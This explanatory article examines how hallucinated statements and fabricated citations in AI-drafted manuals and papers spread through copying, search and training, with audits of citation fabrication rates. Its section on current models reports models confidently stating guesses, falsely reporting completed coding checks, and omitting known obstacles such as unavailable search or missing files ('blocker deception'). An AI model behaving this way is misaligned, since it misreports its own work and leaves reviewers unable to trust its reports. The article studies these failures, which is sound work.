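# How errors in AI-drafted technical documents and training courses spread into practice and into later AI models

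## How a false statement enters an AI draft and travels on

Technical documents tell people how to build, run, repair or certify something. They include maintenance manuals, compliance guides, software documentation, reports on cyberattacks, research papers and training courses. Engineers, analysts and teachers now draft many of these with large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and Claude, which produce text in reply to a written request. Much of the output is sound, but some contains hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements that the model presents as fact. A hallucination in a private chat misleads one person, but once somebody publishes it, readers act on it, other authors copy it, and later AI systems find it through search or learn it in training.

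### From draft to training data

In a hypothetical case, an engineer asks a model to draft the chapter on safety valves for a factory's air compressor maintenance manual. The draft contains forty correct lines and one false one: "Clause 7.4 requires a test of the relief valve every 36 months." The standard in force requires a test every 12 months, in a clause with a different number. The false line goes into the manual with the correct ones.

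The drafting error could have had several causes. The model's training data may not have included the interval, or may have included only an older edition of the standard. Every model has a knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. A standard revised after that date requires version resolution, which means working out which edition of a rule, standard or software library applies on a given date. If the draft had also cited a journal article that does not exist, that would be a fabricated citation. A program that checks references against databases would list the article as an unmatched reference, a category that also includes misprints and real works the databases do not index. Audits of published papers have to separate fabricated citations from these other unmatched references.

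The chapter then goes to a colleague who knows compressors well but has only one afternoon to review sixty pages. The line gives a clause number and a plausible interval, so she leaves it in. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes this more likely. The published manual carries the company's name, and readers can't tell which sentences came from a model, so they lose another cue to check the line.

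A planner enters 36 months in the maintenance schedule, so every valve misses two of the tests the standard requires. Meanwhile, a contractor pastes the page into its own manual, and a training firm puts the interval on a slide. An apprentice who checks the interval finds three documents that agree. This is circular reporting, in which a claim seems to have several sources because people copied it from one document to another.

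The sentence can return to AI systems through retrieval or training. In retrieval, a system searches for documents when someone asks a question and gives them to the model to answer from. If a user asks about relief valves, the search can find the manual and the slide, and the assistant then repeats the wrong interval and cites both. Training is slower. A company that collects web pages to train its next model may collect these pages too, and that model may then state the interval without retrieving any document. Training data written by a model is called synthetic data. Repeated rounds of training on it can lead to model collapse, in which a model loses rare content and then overall quality, but a single wrong interval can also persist in models that have not collapsed.

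### Why a model produces the sentence

A language model is first trained on a vast body of text to give high probability to the word, or strictly the word fragment, that comes next. Manuals contain many sentences saying that a clause requires a test every so many months, so the model learns that form well. But the test interval for a particular valve under a particular standard may appear in only one document, or in none. The model's sentence about that interval will read equally smoothly either way, because the smoothness depends on the form.

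Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, for the first author's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because the birthday is in autumn.

The explanation starts with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from raw text, and compares generating statements with judging them. In the judging test, half the statements are true ones from the training text and half are errors drawn at random, and each must be labelled valid or invalid. Any language model can take this test if a statement counts as valid when the model gives it a probability above a fixed threshold. A model that rarely generated errors would therefore also be good at spotting them. It follows that where valid and invalid statements are hard to tell apart,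 the model must generate errors, at roughly twice the rate at which it mislabels statements, less some correction terms. For a fact with no pattern behind it, labelling is close to a coin toss, and the generated answers are almost all wrong. These errors come from fitting the model to the distribution of language, so the argument doesn't depend on the model producing text one word at a time.

Birthdays are the cleanest case, and for facts of that kind the paper proves a lower limit on the error rate:

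error rate ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training statements of the relevant kind. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions whose answer appears exactly once in the training data, divided by N. E is the smallest number of wrong answers any question has, which is 364 for a birthday, and δ measures how miscalibrated the model is.

Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else. Then sr is 0.20, the second term is 2/364, or about 0.005, and the third is about 0.015. If δ is zero, the model will be wrong at least 18% of the time when questions about birthdays come up in the same proportions as in the training text. This limit holds with at least 99% probability. A companion theorem shows that some calibrated model can keep its errors to about 20.1% in the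 same example, so the 18% limit is close to the best that anyone could prove. With only 10,000 statements, the third term alone is 0.90, so the lower limit falls below zero and excludes no error rate.

Facts seen only once in training matter because their frequency can be used to estimate how often a model will be asked about facts it has never seen. The estimate goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the observations in a large sample appear only once, then about a fifth of the next observations will be new. In the example, about one question in five will concern a person whose birthday the training text never gave. A calibrated model names a date about as often as real text does, and for these people the date is right one time in 365. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) had already proved a version of the limit that did not involve questions or allow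 "I don't know" as an answer.

The limit rests on strict assumptions: the training data contain no errors, each question has one right answer written in one way, and the right answers are random, so knowing one doesn't help with another. Relaxing the first two would tend to raise the error rate. Calibration is the assumption that matters most in practice. Roughly, δ is the gap between the total probability a model gives to its more likely outputs and the share of real text those outputs make up. The usual pretraining objective pushes this gap towards zero, but later training can widen it again. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 showed good calibration before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after. The limit therefore applies to the pretrained model, before its maker turns it into a product. Kalai and colleagues reject the view that hallucination is inevitable in general. They point out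 that a system with a database of questions and answers and a calculator would never hallucinate if it replied "I don't know" to everything else.

For people who draft manuals, the theorem is most useful for predicting where errors will occur. Clause numbers, torque settings, part numbers and inspection intervals are much like birthdays. A reader can't deduce the number of the clause that governs a valve from the valve itself, for example. A model will seldom get a widely taught principle of valve design wrong, because the principle appears in thousands of texts.

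Errors have two causes besides rare facts. First, some models represent a task badly. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, probably because it processes words in chunks. The company's reasoning model, R1, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. Second, models reproduce mistakes in their training text, which is how the relief-valve line would get into a later model.

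After pretraining, companies refine the model with examples, ratings and tests in a stage called post-training. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests reward guessing over admitting ignorance. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 30% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns zero. Any chance of being right therefore makes guessing the better strategy. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but could still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer containing a hallucination.

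"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating the penalty for mistakes in each test question. The question would tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold t, and a mistake would lose t/(1 − t) points. Answering then scores better on average than abstaining exactly when the chance of being right is above t. The penalty is one point at a threshold of 0.5 and nine points at 0.9. For 0.75 the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its own formula gives 3. An author who copied the list without checking the arithmetic would repeat the error. The paper's argument about incentives proves which strategy scores best, but it doesn't establish how much of any particular model's hallucination comes from the way tests are scored.

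### How often current models are wrong

AI laboratories publish error rates in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. These rates come from chats and question sets, so they are only a rough guide to error rates in manuals.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test of the company's September model, Astra, on conversations that ChatGPT users had flagged as containing factual errors. OpenAI counted the responses that contained any error and, separately, those that repeated the flagged error. Astra did substantially better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on both measures, with the largest gains at the fastest settings. OpenAI warns that these conversations are unusually prone to hallucination, so the rates are much higher than in ordinary use. The test may also favor Astra, because questions that earlier models got wrong are harder for those models than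 for one with different weaknesses. The Next Web (2026), reporting on the same launch, said the hallucination rate fell from 12.2% to 4.2%.

An AI model's error rate depends heavily on whether it counts claims or whole responses. Aigazine reported OpenAI's results for an older model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, on prompts meant to resemble real ChatGPT conversations. Only 0.8% of the model's claims were incorrect, but 5.8% of its responses had at least one major error. A long document is more likely to contain an error than a chat reply because it makes more claims. If a chapter made 100 claims, each with an independent 0.8% chance of being false, the chance of at least one false claim would be 55%.

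A model's error rate also depends on whether the questions it declined are counted. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model gave wrong answers to 12.1% of questions on a multilingual test of factual knowledge and answered "Unsure" to 55.2%. If all its other answers were correct, it was wrong on about 27% of the questions it tried to answer. The 27% figure is the more relevant one for someone reading a finished draft, because the draft usually doesn't show which questions the model declined.

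Two later models show the trade-off that Kalai and colleagues describe. Anthropic found that, when tested on factual questions without access to search, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5, so it gave more correct answers and more incorrect ones. Its net accuracy score was slightly lower. In tests of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of.

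None of these percentages compares the same model with and without search, so they cannot show how much search helps. It should help a good deal with rare facts if the right document is online and the search finds it. When the search finds nothing, the model must again either guess or admit that it does not know, and Kalai and colleagues extend their argument to models that search. OpenAI tested one version of this failure. It gave models tasks that would normally need a search, disabled the search tool, and counted how often the final message did not mention that search was unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol left this out ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In a related test on coding tasks, which counted false reports of completed actions, checks and similar work, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was four times Astra's. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke such behaviour, and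 ran both tests without the standard instructions its products include to discourage it.

The next release reversed some of this progress. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, has a section on what the company calls blocker deception. According to the card's summary, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". A missing file is one such obstacle. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, adds that extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions.

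In documentation, an omission of this kind may do more damage than an ordinary factual error. Suppose the engineer had asked an agent to take the test interval from the standard, but the file would not open. An agent that reports the problem delivers a chapter with a known gap. If it fills in an interval without mentioning the failure, the reviewer can reasonably assume the figure came from the standard and will check other pages instead.

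Users' first impressions of GPT-6.2 are consistent with this on plain hallucination, though they are much weaker evidence than a controlled test. *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园 whose headline contrasts soaring scores with disappointing trials, reported developers' complaints about instability, poor communication and more hallucination.

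### Copied misprints before AI

People were copying errors from one document to another long before language models began to write. In the best-known attempt to measure this, *Read before you cite!* (2002), Simkin and Roychowdhury used misprinted references to estimate how many scientists read the papers they cite.

"Read Before You Cite!" examined citations of a famous 1973 physics paper by Kosterlitz and Thouless. Of about 4,300 citations, 196 contained a misprint, but there were only 45 different misprints, and the most common appeared 78 times. Coincidence cannot explain this repetition, because the study estimates that someone who gets one digit of a four-digit page number wrong has only about a one in 10,000 chance of making the same mistake as another author. So 151 of the 196 authors must have copied the reference from somebody else's list. Even if the other 45 all read the original,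 the share of citing authors who had read it is at most 45/196, or 23%.

Some of those 45 probably made their misprint while copying, so Simkin and Roychowdhury modeled the process. In their model, each new author finds the reference in an earlier paper, then either reads the original or copies the reference, with a small chance of adding a new misprint either way. The model estimates that 22% of citing authors read the original. The estimate falls to 17% in a version that assumes the first citation was correct and allows time for misprints to build up. Their follow-up on twelve well-known papers, *Stochastic modeling of citation slips*, concluded that authors copy 70–90% of citations from other papers' reference lists.

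Critics first questioned whether copying a reference shows that a scientist has not read the paper. CITP's *Sloppy Science*, a post on the blog of a technology policy centre at Princeton, objected that a scientist can read a paper with care and still paste the reference from a colleague's list. Simkin and Roychowdhury had anticipated this, replying that before the internet, copying a reference took about as much effort as typing it from the original, and that anyone who followed a misprinted reference to the paper would probably notice the misprint. The second reply fails for an author who already had the paper. They also defined a "reader" generously, as anyone who had at least consulted a trusted source when compiling the reference list, so their estimate concerns checking references rather than reading papers. ORI (2003), from the United States office that deals with research misconduct,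 reported that a physicist who had studied citation statistics thought 20% too low and put the share at 50%.

The statistics also drew criticism on a mailing list for citation researchers. Stegmann (2002), in *Read before you cite!*, granted that the conclusion might be true but thought that some of the equations needed changing. Burrell, a statistical modeller, replied that outliers need explaining and should not be dismissed. The misprint that occurred 78 times is a good candidate for an outlier. It accounts for 40% of all the misprints. Without it, there are 44 different misprints among 118, which raises the upper limit on the share of readers from 23% to 37%.

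The exact share of readers is therefore uncertain, but copying clearly occurred, and that is enough to spread errors. Each of those 151 authors published a reference without checking it against the original, whether or not they had the paper at hand. Other fields have similar cases. *Citing is Easy, Reading is Hard*, a post on the Groningen blog Mindwise, describes an incorrect citation that 21 other papers repeated in identical form.

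### A simple model of spread

Epidemiologists describe an infection by the average number of people whom one case infects. The same idea fits a false sentence. Its reproduction number, R, is the average number of further uncorrected copies that one published copy of an error gives rise to. As an illustration, let

R = c × s × (1 − q)

where c is the average number of times that other authors try to copy the passage, s is the chance that each copy passes review with the error intact, and q is the chance that someone corrects the passage before the copying happens. If R is below 1, each generation of copies is on average smaller than the one before. The expected number of documents containing the error, the first one included, is then 1 + R + R² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − R).

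Suppose two authors try to copy the relief-valve line, each copy has a 40% chance of passing review, and there is a 10% chance that someone corrects the manual in time. R is then 2 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.72, and the error ends up in about 3.6 documents on average. These figures are invented, but varying them shows how the model behaves.

| Copies attempted (c) | Chance of passing review (s) | Chance of earlier correction (q) | R | Expected documents |
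|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.72 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.36 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.08 | no finite total |

Small changes have large effects when R is near 1. When s, the chance that a false statement gets through review, rises from 40% to 50%, the expected total nearly triples. If c, the number of attempted copies per document, rises from two to three, R exceeds 1 and the expected number of documents in the model grows without limit. If AI drafting makes old text easier to reuse and gives reviewers more pages to read, it raises both c and s.

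The misprint data give a rough reproduction number for a real error. If each of the 151 repeated misprints was copied from one earlier misprint, the 196 misprints produced an average of about 0.77 copies each. That is close to the figure in the worked example, and it comes from peer-reviewed literature written by people. The cases varied widely, however, with one misprint accounting for 78 of the 196 and most of the others for a handful at most.

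The formula treats every document as equally likely to be copied, so it does not reflect that inequality. It also assumes that the supply of new documents never runs out and that nobody corrects a copy except at review or at its source. Even above the threshold, most errors may die out on their own. If R is 1.08 and the number of surviving copies per document varies at random around that average (a Poisson distribution), about 86% of errors would do so. The few that keep spreading would account for nearly all of the spread, and an editor looking at a new false sentence has little way of telling whether it will be one of them.

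## Invented citations: how many there are and how they are counted

Fabricated citations are the easiest hallucinations to count because a cited work either exists or does not, and public catalogues list most of the works that do. Outside research papers, fabricated citations have appeared in government reports and court filings, where checking is harder. In May 2026, two teams published very large counts of fabricated citations in research papers. Both examined the same archive of biomedical papers, but one team's rate was about 27 times the other's.

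### Counting the excess

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in four archives. Three of the archives hold preprints, which authors post before peer review: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and the humanities). The fourth, PubMed Central, holds journal articles in medicine and biology, and the team took a random tenth of its papers from 2020 to 2025.

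A program extracted each reference and its title, then looked for a similar title in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two large catalogues of research. This matched 95.1% of the references. A small language model then removed web pages, news articles and other items that such catalogues don't list, which left 2.33% unmatched. A second attempt at reading the titles cut this to 1.54%. Finally, the team looked up the rest in Google Scholar and accepted a reference if they found a clear match or if several papers had cited a work with the same title.

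Many of the references still unmatched at the end are misprinted or uncatalogued, and Zhao and colleagues make no attempt to say which individual ones are fabricated. They use timing instead. The unmatched rate stayed roughly level until late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and then rose. Ordinary misprints and gaps in the catalogues should produce about the same rate every year, so the estimate is, in simplified form:

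hallucinated share now ≈ unmatched share now − unmatched share before 2023

If 1.0% of references went unmatched before 2023 and 1.4% do now, the estimated hallucinated share is 0.4%. The team used a regression for its actual estimates, and those for August 2025 were as follows.

| Archive | Papers examined | References | Hallucinated share, August 2025 | Hallucinated citations that month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
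| arXiv | 1,465,145 | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 261,928 | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 421,698 | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 374,807 | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The monthly count for PubMed Central is too large to come from the sample alone, so it must cover the whole archive. SSRN has by far the highest rate, but 767 invented citations at 1.91% implies only about 40,000 references that month, far fewer than in the other archives.

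If the trend held to the end of the year, the four archives gained 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025. This estimate depends heavily on PubMed Central, which accounts for almost two-thirds of the August total and is the archive where the two audits disagree.

The subtraction shows that unmatched references increased, but not that AI caused the increase. Zhao and colleagues offer supporting evidence that it did. Hallucination rates were higher in arXiv subfields where abstracts showed more signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44), and individual papers followed the same pattern. The steepest rise began only in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. They suggest the delay occurred because AI search and research assistants that assemble citations automatically arrived later.

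The increase is spread across many papers, not confined to a few reckless authors. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. A reader is therefore more likely to meet one invented reference in a list that looks sound than a list that is mostly invented.

Zhao and colleagues also measured how many of these citations get past the people who screen papers. They obtained 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected, and found that 2.2% of the references in them were hallucinated by August 2025, several times the rate in accepted papers. Even so, an estimated 78.8% of nonexistent citations passed moderation. arXiv's moderators don't audit reference lists, so the citations they stop are mostly in manuscripts rejected for other faults. The team also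 traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions in journals, which have editors and peer reviewers, and 85.3% of the hallucinated citations were still there. Both figures are about twice the 40% chance of passing review assumed in the relief-valve example.

### Counting confirmed fabrications

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published the other audit as a letter to *The Lancet*. They examined 2,471,758 papers in PubMed Central's open-access collection, dated January 2023 to 18 February 2026, according to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026). Those papers contained 125.6 million references. The team checked the 97.1 million that had a PubMed identifier, the number the PubMed catalogue gives each paper it lists.

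CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes how a program checked for fabricated references. The program fetched the record behind each identifier and compared it with the printed reference. If the two differed, the reference went through a series of filters meant to remove false alarms. The program then searched for the title in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. A reference counted as fabricated if its title appeared in none of them. If the work was real but the identifier belonged to something else, the program recorded a reference error.

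The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. Most of the affected papers (2,564) had only one or two. At the other extreme, 18 of the 30 references the team checked in a paper on urinary surgery were fabricated, each with a fitting title and the names of real urologists.

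Publishers had taken no action on more than 98% of the affected papers when the team checked in February, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). Topaz gave ThePrint, an Indian news outlet, a more exact figure of 98.4%, which leaves about 45 of the 2,810 papers with a correction or other response. The audit did not appear until May, so many publishers may not have known about the problem then. The figure mainly shows how rarely anyone had found these references without a systematic search.

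### Why the two audits disagree

Topaz's team reported about 4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in 2023, 51.3 in the last quarter of 2025 and 56.9 in early 2026. Zhao's rate, 0.27%, is a share of references rather than a count per paper. The PubMed Central sample contained 19,245,787 references in 374,807 papers, or about 51 per paper, so a rate of 0.27% would mean about 1,390 hallucinated references per 10,000 papers. This is 27 times Topaz's figure for the end of 2025. Zhao estimated 8,140 hallucinated references in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone, twice the number that Topaz's team found in more than three years of papers.

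The most likely explanation is that only references with a PubMed identifier were checked. A paper that does not exist has no identifier, so a fabricated reference can have one only if the author or the model supplied another paper's number, or if software at the publisher or the archive attached the number of the closest match. A reader who commented on Retraction Watch's article thought that software was usually responsible. Requiring an identifier therefore excludes the references most likely to be fabricated before the check begins. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) describes the requirement as a PubMed identifier or a DOI, the permanent code that publishers give to articles. The same objection applies to DOIs.

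The 28.5 million excluded references, about 11.5 per paper, could account for the whole gap. If 1.2% of those from late 2025 were fabricated, that would explain the missing 1,340 or so fabricated references per 10,000 papers. That rate is plausible for a group that contains nearly every reference to a nonexistent work, but the audit did not test it.

Topaz's filters probably removed some fabricated references too. The team estimated that 91% of the references the program labelled fabricated really were (its precision), but did not estimate what share of all fabrications it found (its recall). The team had validated the program on 500 records, but Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, told Retraction Watch that the letter gave too little detail about its methods.

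Zhao's method could instead overcount invented references. Anything that made references harder to match after 2022 would add to the excess, even if no model invented them. For example, authors may now cite more works that the catalogues don't cover. Zhao and colleagues got similar results from several alternative versions of the estimate, and they consider it a lower bound because their title matching is lenient.

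*The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) reports a third estimate, made by *Nature*'s news team and Grounded AI, a company that sells reference checks to publishers. The company's program ranked about 4,000 publications from 2025, from five large publishers, by how suspicious their references looked. The journalists then checked the top 100 by hand and found 65 with at least one reference to a publication that did not seem to exist. If the same rate, 65 in 4,000, held across the roughly seven million scholarly publications of 2025, more than 110,000 would contain such a reference.

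The *Nature* figure also equals about 160 affected publications per 10,000, compared with 22 per 10,000 in Topaz's audit for the same year. The two aren't strictly comparable, because the *Nature* sample covers every subject and includes books. But its figure is about seven times as high even though nobody checked the publications below the top 100, so Topaz's count is best read as a minimum. The twelvefold rise in Topaz's audit is more informative than the level, because the audit applied the same identifier restriction every year. Zhao's estimate is a better guide to scale, though its exact value depends on the pre-2023 baseline staying constant.

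### From the model to the reference list

Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GHOSTCITE*, ran three experiments, on models, published papers and researchers. In the first, they asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science and checked the 331,809 usable ones. The share of these references that did not exist ranged from 14% for a DeepSeek model to 95% for Tencent's Hunyuan, and was 51% for GPT-5.

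All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier. The test was unusually harsh because each prompt asked for 10, 20 or 30 references, so a model that could produce only six real ones had to invent the rest or return fewer than requested. Access to search made no consistent difference. However, Xu and colleagues used an outside service to reach the models, and its search setting may not have turned on the model makers' own search tools.

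The knowledge cutoff affects how often models invent references. Of the references that the models dated to 2000, 28% were false, compared with nearly 99% of those dated to 2025. A model without working search is therefore most likely to invent references when an author asks it for the latest research.

Authors discard many invented citations before publication. In the second experiment, Xu and colleagues checked 2.2 million citations in 56,381 papers published from 2020 to 2025 at eight leading conferences on AI and computer security. Their program flagged 2,530 citations, which 16 research assistants spent about a month checking by hand. More than half (1,301) were valid, 490 pointed to websites and other non-academic sources, and 739 were invalid. Of the invalid citations, 136 cited real works with wrong details, and 603 were untraceable.

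The invalid citations appeared in 604 papers, or 1.07% of the total. The annual rate stayed between 0.76% and 0.98% from 2020 to 2024, then jumped to 1.61% in 2025. People were already publishing references that nobody could trace in the first half of the 2020–2024 period, before ChatGPT existed. Some of the 603 citations may be to internal reports or other works that the public catalogues miss.

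For the third experiment, the team surveyed researchers and received 94 valid responses. Of the respondents, 41.5% said they paste ready-made reference entries into their papers without checking them. Among the 75 who use AI tools, 13 cite AI-suggested papers without reading them. Only 30 answered as reviewers, of whom 23 do not check references thoroughly and 24 had never suspected a fake reference in a submission. The team recruited through social media and email, so the sample may over-represent people who care about the subject. People also tend to overstate their diligence, and the 86.7% of respondents who reported verifying references is hard to reconcile with the 41.5% who said they paste them unchecked.

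Two audits, each of a single field, found the same recent increase. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (*HalluCitation Matters*, 2026) examined 17,842 papers from the three main conferences on language processing. They confirmed at least one nonexistent or badly corrupted reference in 20 papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025, a rise from 0.28% to 2.59% of papers. At the last conference of 2025, the share was 3.7%. They stopped checking each paper after the first confirmed case, so these figures are for papers, not references.

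In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) studied papers on computing education, starting from 113,588 references published since 2021. They confirmed 30 hallucinated references in 14 papers, all from 2025 and 2026. At the field's largest conference, the number of hallucinated references rose from 3 to 17 in a year.

Of those 30 references, 13 were invented outright. The other 17 gave the title of a real paper with false authors, and sometimes a false year or venue. One credited three prominent computing educators with a paper that none of them had written. An audit that matches only titles, as Zhao's and Xu's do, would count all 17 as real. Such hybrids are the majority in this small sample, though Zhao and colleagues thought them too rare to matter much.

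### Wrong references that get copied

Xu and colleagues also found a recent error similar to the repeated misprints Simkin and Roychowdhury studied. Sixteen papers at three AI conferences cite the 2020 paper AugMix with the same wrong subtitle, "A simple method to improve robustness and uncertainty under data shift". The real subtitle is "A Simple Data Processing Method to Improve Robustness and Uncertainty". Google Scholar lists 220 citations of the wrong version.

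This error could have arisen without an AI model. Xu and colleagues found that the "cite" button on OpenReview, the website where many AI conferences review papers, returns the wrong title, and they think this may be the source of the error. If so, most of the sixteen authors could have made the mistake independently, and correcting their papers would not stop the next author from making it. Other errors did spread by copying. The team traced one wrong reference from a paper at a leading conference to later papers.

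As with the older misprints, a few errors account for most of the copying. The ten most repeated wrong references appear 48 times in total, and the second most common appears in seven papers. Most of the 739 invalid citations appear only once in the sample.

Google Scholar now has entries for works that do not exist. It lists works that it has found only in other papers' reference lists, so one fabricated citation can create an entry that looks like a real but obscure publication. Zhao and colleagues counted how many of their unmatched references Google Scholar already listed as cited by other papers. The rate has risen steeply since 2024 in all four archives.

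Sakai and colleagues describe a paper on "distraction-based attack prompts" that Google Scholar lists under the names Wei Chen, Arjun Kumar and Lin Yang, supposedly from a 2024 conference. The conference published no such paper, but at least two real papers cite it.

*The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) found untraceable references in up to 6% of the papers at some 2025 computing conferences. It warns that authors can pick up such references from Google Scholar's "cite" button without using AI. In Xu's survey, 73% of respondents said they usually get their references from that button. This can lead to circular reporting, because an author who finds a doubtful title in Google Scholar will reasonably conclude that the work exists.

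The large audits are also most likely to miss the invented references that have spread furthest. Topaz's team searched Google Scholar before calling a reference fabricated, and Zhao's team accepted a title as real if several papers had cited it. Both methods can still detect an invented reference that only one author used, but one that many authors copied may pass as real.

### When the detector is wrong

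The most serious criticism of these counts comes from a researcher who had to withdraw their own. In January 2026, H. Kemal İlter of Bakırçay University in Turkey reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced. A reader's question prompted İlter to re-examine the data. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) replaced the paper in November and found that none of the 939 "phantom" references in the first version was a confirmed fabrication.

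The first version extracted its references from PDF files, which store the position of letters on a page and often lose the spaces between words. When the space after a DOI disappeared, the program read the DOI and the web address that followed as one long code. That code led nowhere, so the program recorded it as a hallucinated identifier. This explains 116 of the 154 supposedly broken links. Another 208 supposedly hallucinated identifiers matched no entry in any reference list, and were probably scraps of tables and captions. Of the 731 that matched an entry, 652 led to the work the author had cited.

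For the second version, İlter read the reference lists from the papers' source files and checked the doubtful cases by hand. Of 9,012 scholarly references, 13 (0.14%) were fabricated. Nine of these were in papers from which the first version had failed to extract any references. The first version had missed all 13 and raised 939 false alarms.

Programs that look for fabricated references can be expected to raise many false alarms, because such references are rare. Suppose 30 of every 10,000 references are fabricated, and a program catches all of them but wrongly flags 1% of the real ones. It will flag 30 fabricated references and about 100 real ones, so roughly three in four of its flags will be wrong. Existing programs wrongly flag a far larger share of real references. When Badalova and Mayr tried five of them on a set containing 71 real references, each wrongly flagged between 20 and 53.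 In every audit below, checks by hand showed that most of the program's flags were wrong.

| Audit | Program's flags | Cases confirmed by hand | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 2,530 references | 739 | 29% |
| Sakai and colleagues | 2,950 papers | 295 | 10% |
| Denny and colleagues | 464 references | 30 | 6% |
| İlter, second version | 326 references | 13 | 4% |
| İlter, first version | 939 references | 0 | 0% |

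İlter's correction undermines any estimate made by extracting references from PDFs and reporting the program's flags as fabrications. It affects the other audits described here much less. Xu's and Sakai's teams worked from PDFs, but people inspected every case they counted, so extraction errors are more likely to hide fabrications than to add false ones. Topaz's team used references already in structured form and checked a sample of the results.

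Zhao's estimate is more open to error because nobody confirmed the individual references behind it. The team extracted references from PDFs for about 39% of arXiv papers, while the other three archives supplied theirs as structured data. Subtracting the pre-2023 rate cancels out extraction errors if their rate stayed constant, so they would inflate the estimate only if they became more common after 2022.

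İlter's new figure is also a rough check on Zhao's. The 50 surveys date from September 2025 to January 2026, and their rate of 0.14% is about a third of Zhao's 0.39% for arXiv. The 95% confidence interval, which treats every reference as independent, runs from 0.08% to 0.25% and would exclude Zhao's figure. But 11 of the 13 fabrications were in two papers, so the real uncertainty is wider. İlter also counted only references that looked fabricated on individual inspection. The comparison supports a rate of a few per thousand, though Zhao's arXiv estimate may be somewhat high.

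Nine of İlter's 13 cases recombined pieces of real publications. Two carried the correct arXiv number of the paper they distorted, so a program that only checked whether the number worked would have approved them. An automated comparison of author names exposed just two of the nine. İlter found the others by reading the entries.

### Real sources that do not support the claim

All these audits check only whether the cited work exists, not whether it supports the sentence that cites it. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research ethics at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that fabricated references were "low-hanging fruit", and that inaccurate, biased or incomplete citations were the bigger problem. Zhao and colleagues agree that citing real papers for claims they do not contain is more common and harder to detect.

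Researchers call a citation that misrepresents its source a quotation error, even when the author paraphrases. To find one, somebody must read the cited work and compare it with the claim. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2015 review of studies of these errors in medicine, which put the overall error rate at 25.4% and the rate of major errors at 11.9%. Rates in individual studies ranged from 6.7% to more than 80%, partly because the studies judged errors differently. A 2017 review of 15 studies, cited in *sciwrite-lint* (2026), found a rate of 14.5% (95% confidence interval 10.5% to 18.6%). Most of those errors were major, meaning that the source failed to back the claim, contradicted it or had nothing to do with it.

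Even the lower of these averages is more than 50 times Zhao's rate of hallucinated references in PubMed Central. At 14.5%, a paper with 51 references would have about seven that do not properly support the text. Both reviews appeared before ChatGPT, so they measure human error and cannot show whether AI drafting has made these errors more or less common.

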